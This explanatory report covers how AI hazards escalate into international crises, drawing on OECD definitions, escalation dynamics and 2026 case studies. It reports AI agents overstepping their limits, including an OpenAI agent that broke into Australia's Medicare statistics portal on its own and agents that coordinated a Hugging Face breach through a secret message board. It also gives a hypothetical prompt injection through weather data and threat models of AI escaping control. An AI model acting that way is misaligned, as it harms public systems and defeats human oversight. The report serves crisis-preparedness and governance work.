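# AI crises: how hazards escalate and how an international framework could stop them

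## What AI hazards, incidents, emergencies and crises are

An AI crisis is an event involving artificial intelligence that is too threatening, urgent and uncertain for ordinary procedures to handle. Governments and researchers have not agreed on a definition, so this is a working one. Three lesser stages can come before a crisis. An AI hazard is a situation in which an AI system could plausibly cause harm but has not yet done so. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system has led to harm. An AI emergency requires immediate action, but existing emergency arrangements may still contain it.

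Suppose a company sells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to electricity utilities in several countries, where it balances supply against demand. An engineer notices that the agent sometimes acts on commands hidden in the weather data it reads. It has caused no harm yet, so this is a hazard. A month later, someone uses the flaw against one utility, and a town loses power for an hour until staff switch the agent off and restore supply by hand. This is an incident. The next week, the same thing happens at three utilities in one evening. The national grid operator has perhaps an hour to decide whether to disconnect the agent everywhere, and it has the legal power and a rehearsed procedure to do so. This is an emergency. Now suppose the operator acts too late and the emergency becomes a crisis. Blackouts cross two borders, and hospitals run on generators. Nobody can tell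 whether the agent is malfunctioning or a hostile state is steering it, and the company is based in a fourth country where no one knows whom to call.

### The OECD's definitions

The usual starting point for the first two stages is work by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out five definitions, based on a review of more than 30 existing frameworks and, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, over 18 months of deliberation among experts and officials.

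They define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. Four kinds of harm count: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and damage to property, communities or the environment. They define a hazard the same way, except that the harm need only be plausible. The other three terms are more serious versions of these two.

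| Term | Has harm occurred? | What the definition requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | No | An incident could plausibly follow |
| Serious AI hazard | No | A serious incident or a disaster could plausibly follow |
| AI incident | Yes | Any of the four kinds of harm |
| Serious AI incident | Yes | A death or serious injury to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious violation of rights; or serious damage to property, communities or the environment |
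| AI disaster | Yes | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its own capacity to cope |

Whether harm has occurred is a question of fact, though sometimes a hard one. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to judge how serious the harm is. Whether an event is a disaster depends on how the damage compares with the affected society's means of dealing with it, so the same blackout could be a disaster for a small island state but not for a large country. The OECD adapted this test from the definitions of disaster used by the United Nations and the Red Cross.

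In the grid example, the flaw is a serious hazard from the start because a long blackout can kill people. The town's hour without power is an incident, but probably not a serious one, because a disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible to count as a serious incident, and the power came back. If the outage had killed even one person in the town's hospital, it would be a serious incident.

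The definitions cover malfunction and deliberate misuse, physical and psychological harm, and harm that arises when several AI systems interact. Because they include the phrase "series of events", many small incidents can together count as a serious one. Near misses, events that almost caused harm and exposed a weakness, count as hazards.

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, compares three other definitions with the OECD's. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts near misses and unverified allegations as incidents. The European Union's AI Act has a narrower category of "serious incident", which covers only events that have led to death, grave injury or comparable damage. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines "critical safety incidents" to include a model evading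 its developer's control. A company that operates in both the EU and California may therefore have to report an event in one but not in the other. The experts at the meeting also disagreed about whether a harm that spreads gradually through society, such as job losses from automation, is an incident.

The OECD's five definitions leave out time, so a flaw that will kill people tonight and one that might do so in ten years are both serious hazards. This is reasonable, because the definitions were meant to make records comparable between countries. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) built a reporting form of 29 criteria on the definitions and expressly left aside how to respond to an incident. Officials who have to act need terms that take speed into account.

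### Emergencies and crises

In May 2025, The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, published an explainer by M. L. M. Nguyen on what counts as an AI crisis and how to prepare for one. It distinguishes three stages, which *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises. An incident is limited in scope, does not spill over widely and allows recovery. An emergency moves faster and calls for immediate government intervention, nationally or even internationally. A crisis, the most severe stage, is a disruption that does large-scale harm and often spreads across borders or sectors.

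The two schemes define "incident" differently. The OECD counts every disaster as an incident, whereas Nguyen no longer calls an event an incident once it has spread out of control. The OECD's wider definition is more practical for reporting, because whoever files the first report rarely knows how far the event will go. The meaning of "emergency" also varies. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, use it for catastrophes with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which Nguyen would presumably call crises.

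Nguyen defines a crisis by the amount of harm. Political scientists who study crises in general, such as Arjen Boin and Paul 't Hart, start from the position of the people who have to make decisions, and they identify three features of a crisis.

- **Threat.** Something a society regards as basic is in danger: lives, essential services, national security, the constitutional order.
- **Urgency.** The decision cannot wait for the ordinary procedure, whether that is a committee, a court or a full investigation.
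- **Deep uncertainty.** Those in charge do not know what is causing the event, how far it will spread or what their own measures will do, and experts cannot give them reliable odds.

A crisis combines a grave threat, urgency and uncertainty. A dam that engineers expect to burst at noon is a grave and urgent threat, but it is an emergency rather than a crisis because the authorities know what is happening and can evacuate the valley by a standard plan. Scientists' disagreement about the risks of AI over the next twenty years involves a threat and uncertainty, but it is not urgent because there is still time for research and legislation. In the grid example, uncertainty turns the emergency into a crisis. The government does not know whether the agent is malfunctioning, which would need a technical remedy, or a foreign state is steering it, which would make the blackout an attack. It therefore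 has to weigh retaliation against the chance that it is wrong.

By these criteria, a crisis can begin before anyone has been hurt. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a powerful AI model, the numbers that someone needs to run the trained system. If the model can give expert help with building a biological weapon, the threat is extreme, there is little time to act, and no one knows where the copies are. On the OECD's scale, this is still only a serious hazard. Gomez and colleagues argue that such thefts should trigger an immediate international response, because the developer who notices the theft cannot see the resulting harm, which may be irreversible by the time someone confirms it.

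A defect can injure many people without causing a crisis if its cause is plain and the manufacturer can withdraw the product. Severe events tend to be crises, but measuring severity is a poor way to tell whether an event is one. The exact boundary is disputed, and governments may have political reasons to avoid calling an event a crisis.

### Prevention, preparedness, response and recovery

Emergency managers commonly divide their work into four phases. Prevention makes the event less likely. In the grid example, the company tests the agent against hidden commands before selling it. Preparedness is needed because prevention will sometimes fail. It covers what must be in place beforehand, such as legal powers, trained staff, telephone numbers and a way of running the grid without the agent. Response begins when the event does, and is meant to contain it and protect people. Recovery restores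 what was lost and includes finding out what went wrong so that it does not happen again.

Some countries divide the cycle differently. China's Emergency Response Law, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, combines prevention and preparedness into one phase and makes monitoring and early warning a separate phase, before response and recovery. TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has applied this sequence to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In guidelines issued in September 2025, the committee asks providers to invest in preparations, monitor their systems continuously, act quickly in an emergency and assess their own performance afterwards. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. A separate early-warning phase makes sense for AI because an unnoticed flaw may be running in thousands of copies of a system at once.

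The practical tasks of AI crisis work fall across these phases:

- Detecting hazards and getting people to report them serves prevention if the warning comes in time to fix the flaw, and response if it does not.
- Sorting the reports decides which events move from routine handling to a national or international response.
- Channels between governments and written response plans do their work during the response, but someone has to build them during preparedness. Plans also have to provide for recovery.
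- Exercises belong to preparedness. They are the cheapest way to learn that a plan does not work.
- An international framework would connect all of these between countries, including the inquiry afterwards.

Writers on AI define "preparedness" differently. Nguyen, as summarised by Gomez and colleagues, defines it as the capacity to stop hazards, incidents and emergencies from growing into a crisis, and to limit the damage if they occur. Zhang and colleagues focus mostly on the first part, comparing their interest to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They recommend that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safety measures when a model crosses a threshold, which most people would call prevention. The difference affects what a government spends money on, because a country could follow all of Zhang and colleagues' advice and still have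 no staff on duty to respond to a power grid failure.

Preparation can also fit one forecast too closely. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recounts that an influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not account for spread by people without symptoms, a defining feature of COVID-19. This problem is worse for AI, because experts disagree enormously about how fast the technology will develop, and new capabilities can appear abruptly.

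### How preparedness became a subject of AI governance

Governments have planned for pandemics, terrorism and nuclear accidents for decades. The idea of doing the same for AI is recent, and much of its early development happened over a few months in 2024.

In July 2024, Wasil, Smith and colleagues published *AI Emergency Preparedness*, which examined whether the US federal government could detect and respond to sudden national security threats from AI. They considered three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control after its developer uses it to speed up AI research, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, and users get round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, they asked how the government would find out, what it could then do, and what was missing. In the first scenario, worried employees at the company see the danger but do not know which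 official to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The study therefore recommended a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies. Its ten recommendations also included inspectors stationed inside AI companies, regular drills and a dedicated emergency unit. Wasil and colleagues also noted that the government's National Preparedness Report did not mention risks from AI. Invented scenarios can reveal gaps in preparedness, such as the lack of a known contact, but they cannot show how likely the threats are, and the study claims only that they are plausible.

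Two months later, in September 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists signed a non-binding statement that called on governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. Zhang and colleagues report that the signatories included the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan. The scientists' agreement was notable because the two sides' governments agreed on little about AI.

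Soon afterwards, in December 2024, China's TC260 published a draft of its emergency guidelines. In February 2025 a new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and in April President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Zhang and colleagues point out, however, that Chinese regulation still deals mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems.

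Elsewhere, research institutes did most of the work in 2025. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites the judgement of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that governments were underprepared for a major AI incident within one to three years. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, covers only incidents in which people can no longer direct or stop a system. The Future Society reported that, according to the experts who met in December 2025, many organisations had response plans, but the plans were often untested and staff had either never trained on the procedures or forgotten them.

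By 2026 the question had shifted from whether governments should prepare to what they should have ready. Gomez and colleagues worked on rules for deciding which incidents need an international response. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding agreements close to impossible in normal times. They think governments should draft treaties now, ready for the brief period after a crisis when resistance collapses. These drafts would not by themselves shorten a crisis such as a blackout. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues returned to operational preparation. They argued that earlier studies had planned for single threats or a few chosen scenarios, and that governments need a list of things they must be able to do in many different futures. They identified 65 such capabilities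 and rated 13 of them in a trial run.

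## How an AI incident can grow into an international crisis

An incident escalates when it grows in severity, reach or political consequence, and it can grow in one of these without the others. A fault can black out half a continent without any government blaming another, and a break-in that damages nothing can bring two rivals close to conflict. Dependence on shared models, the speed of AI systems and the links between sectors increase the direct damage. Late disclosure, wrong attribution and panic mostly increase the harm people cause when they react.

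### How the damage spreads

Many companies build their products on the same few AI models. If ten hospitals each use a different system to decide which patients to see first, and each system has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, the chance that all ten fail together is one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten use the same model and the fault lies in that model, the chance is 1 per cent. Each hospital's own risk is unchanged, so none has a reason of its own to switch, but the country is far more likely to have all ten systems fail at once. Copies of a model also share security flaws, so a hidden command that gets past one copy will usually get past them all.

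A fallback that does not run on the same model, such as a competitor's model or a paper procedure that staff still practise, would interrupt this escalation. Developers can also release an update to a small share of customers first and withdraw it if it fails. This does not help with flaws that have been in the model from the start, so governments need to know in advance which essential services depend on which model.

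Speed is a separate problem, because an AI agent can carry out hundreds of steps before anyone has read the first alert. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), published by the American security think tank CNAS, lists tight coupling and automation bias among the dangers of putting AI into complex systems. In a tightly coupled system, one part affects the next so quickly that nobody has time to step in. Automation bias is people's habit of trusting a machine's output over their own judgement, so even an operator who has time to step in may not do so.

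In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, coordinating the attack through a secret message board. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. Developers cannot contain a breach they learn about a week late, so the safeguards have to work automatically. Developers can limit what an agent can reach, and they can install a circuit breaker, a rule that halts the system when its behaviour passes a set limit. Wilkinson and colleagues list circuit breakers and shutdown protocols among the tools that a crisis response requires. But a limit strict enough to catch a runaway agent early will also stop agents that are working properly. Stopping a model that a hospital depends on is itself an incident, so the hospital needs a fallback before anyone installs the circuit breaker.

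Damage also moves between sectors because each needs what the others produce. Water pumps need electricity, power companies need telephone networks, and all of them have to pay staff and suppliers. Generators, fuel and cash reserves keep services running for a while, and separate computer networks keep an intruder in one sector from reaching the next. Someone also has to compare the sectors' reports, since each regulator at first sees only a fault in its own sector. After an AI breach in 2026, Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed the government's readiness. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* concludes that AI will change the likelihood and severity of many hazards besides cyberattacks, and that the agencies leading the response to each hazard need to revise their plans.

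### How the reaction makes it worse

A company that notices its own incident late, or keeps quiet about it, loses time in which the incident would have been easier to contain. Meanwhile, anyone else who finds the flaw can exploit it. Companies have ordinary reasons to delay: they want to be sure of the facts, they fear lawsuits, and they may not know whom to tell. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of the US Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. According to one of them, cited by Fortune (2026) in September, the company refused to answer. No American law required it to disclose such incidents. CNAS worries more about China, where the state censors information about accidents. Delays would be shorter with legal reporting deadlines, an office that reads reports day and night, and some protection for companies whose early reports turn out to contain mistakes.

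Attribution means establishing which system, and which person or state behind it, caused an event. AI makes this harder because an AI agent may act without any person or state directing it to. Investigators who find an intruder in a government network usually ask which state or gang sent it, but an AI agent may have broken in on its own while looking for data, and the traces can look much the same. Two governments can then escalate a conflict while each acts reasonably on what it knows. If one wrongly blames the other and disables some of its servers, the other's leaders know they did nothing, so they see an unprovoked attack and retaliate.

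A denial from the accused government does not settle whether it was responsible, because a guilty government would also deny it. Independent evidence is more useful, especially the developer's record of what its AI agents did. Governments can share this evidence through an incident line, a dedicated channel between them. They can also decide on defence and retaliation separately, because they need to fix the network vulnerability urgently but can usually wait for the evidence before retaliating.

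Panic can spread even when everyone acts rationally. If depositors expect others to withdraw their money from a bank, each has reason to withdraw first, and a sound bank can fail. People rush to buy petrol and medicines, or to sell shares, for the same reason. Deposit guarantees and automatic halts in share trading work because they reduce the advantage of acting first. Outside finance, governments depend mostly on people believing them, and CNAS points out that AI can weaken a state's ability to cope with a crisis by filling public debate with unreliable information. A minister who admits early what the government does not know will probably keep more trust than one who has to retract a confident statement.

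### Three starting points

Wilkinson and colleagues take their classification of AI risks from the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a review of the scientific evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A crisis can begin with malicious use, when someone deliberately uses AI to do harm; with a malfunction, when a system does harm that nobody intended; or with a systemic failure, which arises from society's reliance on AI. The researchers expect any of these to spread. For example, a cyberattack could cause a market panic, and a breakdown could give attackers an opening. The three cascades below are hypothetical, but each starts with a kind of event that Wilkinson and colleagues describe.

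In a hypothetical case of malicious use, a criminal gang wants a ransom from a company that processes card payments in six countries. On a Friday night the gang's AI agents find an unpatched flaw, and within an hour cards stop working. By Saturday noon shops accept only cash and the cash machines are empty. Someone circulates a fake recording in which a central banker announces a freeze on deposits, and people queue outside banks that are financially sound. Investigators recognise a tool that a rival state's hackers used last year, and a minister says so on television. The rival government, which had no part in the attack, puts its own cyber forces on alert. A larger reserve of banknotes would have kept the queues short, and the rival state would have stayed out of it if the minister had waited before speaking publicly.

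Suppose a navy's AI surveillance system, after an update, mistakes a fishing fleet for landing craft. It raises the alert level and switches on targeting radars. Across the strait, the neighbour's system detects the radars and raises its own alert. The first system then reports foreign forces at high readiness, and the officer on duty takes this as confirmation of the threat, although the neighbour was only responding to the original mistake. She has four minutes to decide, which is too little time to send a plane to check, and the system's reports have been accurate all year. A rule against raising the alert level on the evidence of only one kind of sensor would have stopped the escalation at the start, and a call between the two headquarters could still stop it.

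A systemic failure can happen without an attacker or a faulty model. For example, two of the largest AI providers might rent space in the same group of data centres, which shuts down after a cooling failure. Their customers' software switches automatically to a third provider, which fails under the load because everyone had chosen the same fallback. Supermarkets cannot place orders. Banks lose the system that checks payments for fraud and have to choose between blocking every payment and letting every payment through. By evening, thieves have noticed which banks are letting payments through. The government of the country where the providers are based then orders them to restore domestic customers first, so hospitals abroad have to wait. That order turns an engineering problem into an international dispute. Governments could avoid the dispute by agreeing beforehand that providers should restore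 service to hospitals first, regardless of country.

Responders often cannot tell what kind of event they are facing. In June 2026, an AI system broke into an Australian government server without being told to. The break-in would have looked like an ordinary attack to the agency that ran the server.

### The Medicare portal breach

The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In November 2026 the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to give a detailed chronology up to mid-September. The dates below are in Australian time.

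- 19 June: OpenAI's researchers have asked an internal agent, which lacks the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research spending on medicine. The agent tries and fails to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between four and five in the morning it breaks into Medicare's statistics portal instead. It finds a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password, reads internal files and settings, and writes a small test file.
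- 12 August: By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of past test and training runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia at 2.42 in the morning, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September: Security staff find the email in their daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: They confirm the flaw and report it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre.
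- 19 September: Nine days after the email, the news reaches the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.
- 24 September: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach in New York, where he is attending the United Nations General Assembly. The transcript, Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), records that he had expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese objects both to the delay and to the use of a public mailbox, and sets up a taskforce.
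- 29 September: OpenAI apologises. It also promises money for Australia's cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026), which describes the breach as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.
- 6 October: Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appears before Australian lawmakers. The company concedes that it botched its handling of the incident, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports.
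- 10 November: The government announces a dedicated AI safety regulator and accepts all 18 recommendations of the review it had ordered.

Albanese's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI was responsible for 83 of those days, because it took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to write. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, quotes security researcher Ax Sharma, who said that if OpenAI cannot monitor its own agents in real time, other organisations should assume that they cannot either, unless they install dedicated monitoring. Sending the email to a public inbox was a smaller and easily avoidable failure, which a hotline of the kind Wasil and colleagues had proposed two years earlier would have prevented.

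The policy response was large for an incident of this size. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator will be able to impose significant penalties on companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents to the government quickly. The government will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. PM&C also recommends encouraging AI companies to do research and safety work in Australia, to give the government more leverage over them. The two aims may conflict, since companies can do their research in countries with lighter penalties.

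The breach did not become a crisis, because little was at stake and the intrusion was over before any official heard of it. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data. Investigators had found no sign of a wider compromise of the agency's network. Australia also knew who was responsible, because OpenAI identified its own agent, and the company is based in an allied country. Good design helped, since a public statistics server that holds no patient records limits what any intruder can take. Australia was also lucky, because the flaw presumably stayed open for almost three months after the breach, and a hostile intelligence service could have used it too.

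The incident would have been far more dangerous if the agent had reached and damaged the systems that pay benefits, leaving people without money while officials worked out what had happened. It would also have been more dangerous if Australian analysts had found the intruder themselves and heard nothing from OpenAI. They would have been investigating an unknown party inside a government agency while hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea were targeting the country. Even after Albanese named OpenAI, a journalist asked him whether a state was behind the breach. Several such discoveries in the same week would have looked like a coordinated campaign. This was plausible, since OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) admits to unauthorised access to government "websites", in the plural, and Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*,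 reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

### Can many small attacks add up to a crisis?

In autumn 2026 the number of cyberattacks by people using AI rose sharply. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*,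 2026). Australia's cyber intelligence agency had already issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, 80 per cent more than before (The Straits Times, *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*, 2026).

These figures measure activity rather than damage. Some of the Japanese breaches probably had nothing to do with AI. The British agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

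Many small attacks can amount to a crisis if they overwhelm the people handling them. In the Japanese figures, reports rose from fewer than 7 a day in the spring to about 52 a day in October. An office that could investigate 10 a day would keep up in the spring. In October it would fall behind by 42 a day, and after 16 days it would have a backlog of more than 650. Any one of those could be a break-in at a power company that needed a response within the hour. The individual attacks would be no worse than before, but the office could no longer tell which ones were serious, so it would face the uncertainty and time pressure of a crisis.

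Small attacks can also have a common cause. In October, Australian officials took several government websites offline for urgent repairs because security researchers using AI had found vulnerabilities in a widely used programming language. If criminals had found them first, they could have attacked thousands of sites in a few days. Each victim would have reported a separate incident, and someone would have had to notice that the incidents had the same cause.

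On the available evidence, the autumn attacks were not a crisis, because defenders knew what was happening and had a remedy, though many organisations had not applied it. If attacks continue at this level, they may become a standing condition, meaning a continuing harm that is spread thinly over many people and that no single event starts or ends. Governments can handle that with better security rules and more staff. The FBI's warning raises a worse possibility, because simultaneous failures in power, water and hospitals would leave much less time to respond.

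### How Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic dealt with a similar danger at the hazard stage. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at hacking than earlier models, so Anthropic withheld it from the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. This gave defenders a head start of about two months before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. That release had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

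The size of the hazard is disputed. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Exploiting a flaw means building an attack that works, whereas defenders mainly need to find flaws so they can repair them. If Epoch AI is right, the restriction kept a dangerous tool from attackers but may have helped defenders less than its publicity suggested.

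The estimate also suggests a limit to what a company can achieve by holding back a model. On the earlier trend, other models would have reached the same level by about November. The attackers whom the British agency described that autumn were using cheap open models and resold access, which Anthropic's restriction could not affect. Nobody can say how many attacks the delay prevented. Still, repairing a flaw before anyone exploits it removes the need for attribution, emergency shutdowns and public reassurance, and two months is enough to repair a good deal of software. However, Anthropic chose who received the model, and organisations outside the programme had to wait for others to share their repairs.

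### The case that existing services are enough

Sceptics can argue from these events that most AI incidents stay local and that existing cyber and emergency services absorb them. The Medicare breach harmed no patient, and Albanese called its direct implications minor. Marles said that the government's review showed "really good cybersecurity protections" and that Australia's cyber agencies were among the best in the world. The British agency responded to the autumn attacks by repeating its long-standing advice. CNAS, which takes AI catastrophes seriously, notes that many of the risks are variants of risks that the US government already prioritises, such as biological attacks and financial meltdowns. On this view, special arrangements for AI would duplicate the work of experienced services and take staff away from them.

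This is probably right about most incidents, but it is a weaker guide to rare, large ones. A long record of incidents that stayed small is weak evidence of how likely many services are to fail together, because that depends on how many of them share a model, which can change within a year. The security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia and four other English-speaking countries, warned in June 2026 that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months, according to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*. The Medicare breach also didn't test how quickly existing services can stop an AI agent, because the agent had finished almost three months before they knew about it.

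PM&C's review is less reassuring than Marles's summary of it. It concludes that the government's procedures were well designed and tested for malicious cyberattacks, but not suited to recognising this new kind of incident. Services Australia's security staff confirmed the flaw reasonably quickly, within five days of the email. But officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so the government was slow to consider the policy implications of an AI agent breaking in by itself. Australia's AI Safety Institute, whose work is most relevant to that question, heard about the breach on the ninth day.

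## Deciding whether an event counts as a crisis, and who decides

Australian officials responded slowly to the Medicare breach partly because they did not know what kind of event it was. Calling an event a crisis can bring emergency powers, money and foreign help, but it can also frighten people into emptying their bank accounts. Governments need a test for deciding whether an event is a crisis, and somebody with the authority to apply it.

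### Four tests for a crisis

The simplest test is the size of the harm. For its 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment, the US Department of Homeland Security set minimum losses for a national-level event. According to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), the minimum was $100 million for an earthquake, a flood or a cyberattack on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for a cyberattack on data. Fixed sums leave politicians little room to argue, but losses take weeks to add up, and officials have to decide long before then.

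CNAS instead compares the event with the state's capacity to respond. An emergency calls for a local response and a disaster for a regional one. A catastrophe causes large-scale loss of life or economic damage and needs the highest levels of government, which at first either cannot manage the effects or mismanage them. An existential event would overwhelm every state. Officials can use this scale to see which level of government should take charge. But it also means that declaring a crisis involves admitting the government cannot cope, which few ministers will want to do.

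A crisis can also depend on what decision-makers perceive. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, start from a definition in which political and administrative leaders must perceive threat, urgency and deep uncertainty, the familiar features of a crisis. On this view, a threat that nobody has noticed is not yet a crisis. They contrast this with an objective definition, common in disaster research, in which a flood or cyberattack is a crisis whatever anyone thinks of it.

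Finally, officials can ask whether the affected country needs help or cooperation from others. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses a version of this test for disease outbreaks. Even severe harm does not meet the test if it stays within the country's borders and the country has everything it needs to cope.

The four tests give different answers for the Medicare breach:

| Test | Was the Medicare breach a crisis? |
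|---|---|
| Size of harm | No. The agent reached no individual's medical data. |
| Capacity exceeded | No for the technical work, since staff confirmed the flaw within five days of the email. Arguably yes for recognising what had happened, because the government's procedures did not fit an AI agent that broke in by itself. |
| Perceived threat, urgency and uncertainty | Not before OpenAI's email. Partly afterwards: the prime minister was extremely concerned, but the intrusion was long over. |
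| Need for help across borders | Yes, in one respect. Only OpenAI, an American company, had the records of what its agent had done. |

The perception test gives the strangest result. By that test, there was no crisis in August because no official knew about the flaw, even though it was presumably still open. The test reasonably describes how governments behave, but it is useless for judging whether their warning systems work.

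The best starting test for an international framework is whether an event requires help across borders, because only that test shows whether foreign governments have a role. The framework also needs a minimum level of harm or danger, or every fraud that runs through a foreign server would qualify as a crisis.

### Three disputes about what to count

The experts who met at the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law in December 2025 could not even agree on what an incident is. The Future Society records three disputes.

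Some definitions cover only proven harm, while others include near misses and hazards. People who want to count near misses argue that they provide early warnings, which are lost if a rule applies only after an injury. Others worry that a regulator that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook a serious one. The Medicare case supports counting near misses, because an alert about the agent's failed attempt on another Australian agency might have stopped it before it reached the portal. People at the meeting also disagreed about whether companies should have duties before any harm occurs. Supporters said that some harms are irreversible and spread quickly. Opponents called such duties burdensome and speculative, and expected politicians to attack them as "overreach".

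The experts also disagreed about whether to include deliberate misuse, such as fraud with a deepfake, a convincing fake video or recording. The system works as its developer intended, so there is no defect to repair, and the police already deal with fraud. But the victim loses just as much money as if a defect had caused the loss, and the developer can often close the account or tighten the safeguards. For crisis work, the case for including misuse is stronger, because responders who could not yet rule out an attack would otherwise not know whether their procedures applied.

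The hardest dispute is about diffuse effects, such as AI quickly replacing a large share of office workers. Some experts would call this the normal functioning of the technology. It has no single cause that an investigator could identify, and it is hard to say who would report it or when. Others regard it as a reportable harm to society, or even a crisis. Their best argument is that definitions determine what governments monitor, so a harm outside the definition may grow without anyone measuring it.

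The Future Society recommends a broad definition with duties that increase with severity. Companies would have to report severe incidents and could choose to report near misses. This is sensible for reporting, where a mistake wastes a few hours of someone's time. But declaring a crisis may shut down a service that hospitals use, so the definition of a crisis should be much narrower than that of a reportable incident.

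### Crises that build slowly

Most research on crises has studied events with a clear beginning and end, such as the Cuban missile crisis. Boin and colleagues describe a different kind, the creeping crisis. In a creeping crisis, a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems develops over time, and smaller events give early signs of it. Public attention rises and falls, and the authorities do too little about the threat.

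One of their examples is AIDS, which killed many Americans in the early 1980s. The Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. In the Netherlands, experts warned for years about the growing power and violence of drug gangs. Politicians made the gangs a priority in September 2019, the day after a gunman killed Derk Wiersum, a lawyer who represented a witness against a gang leader.

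In both cases, the danger and the attention it received grew at different speeds. Hudson's death did not make the virus more dangerous, and the gangs were hardly stronger the day after the murder than the day before. This is why a slow-building crisis has no natural moment to declare it. Each day is only slightly worse than the last, so a minister who did not declare a crisis yesterday will find it hard to explain why today is different. Partial success can delay the decision further, because people stop worrying when the authorities deal with one symptom, even though the underlying threat continues to grow.

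The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026 had some of these features. Nobody could have named the week in which it became a crisis, if it ever did. Some slow harms will persist indefinitely, and declaring a crisis is the wrong response to them. For the rest, a government can set a threshold in advance, such as a certain number of uninvestigated breaches, and agree to hold a formal review when it is reached. Any such number is arbitrary, but setting one is better than waiting for an event such as a celebrity's death to draw attention to the problem. A slow-building crisis gives governments time to act, but it also means they cannot use the excuse that they could not have seen it coming. Boin and colleagues think such crises erode trust in public institutions partly for this reason.

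### Loss of control

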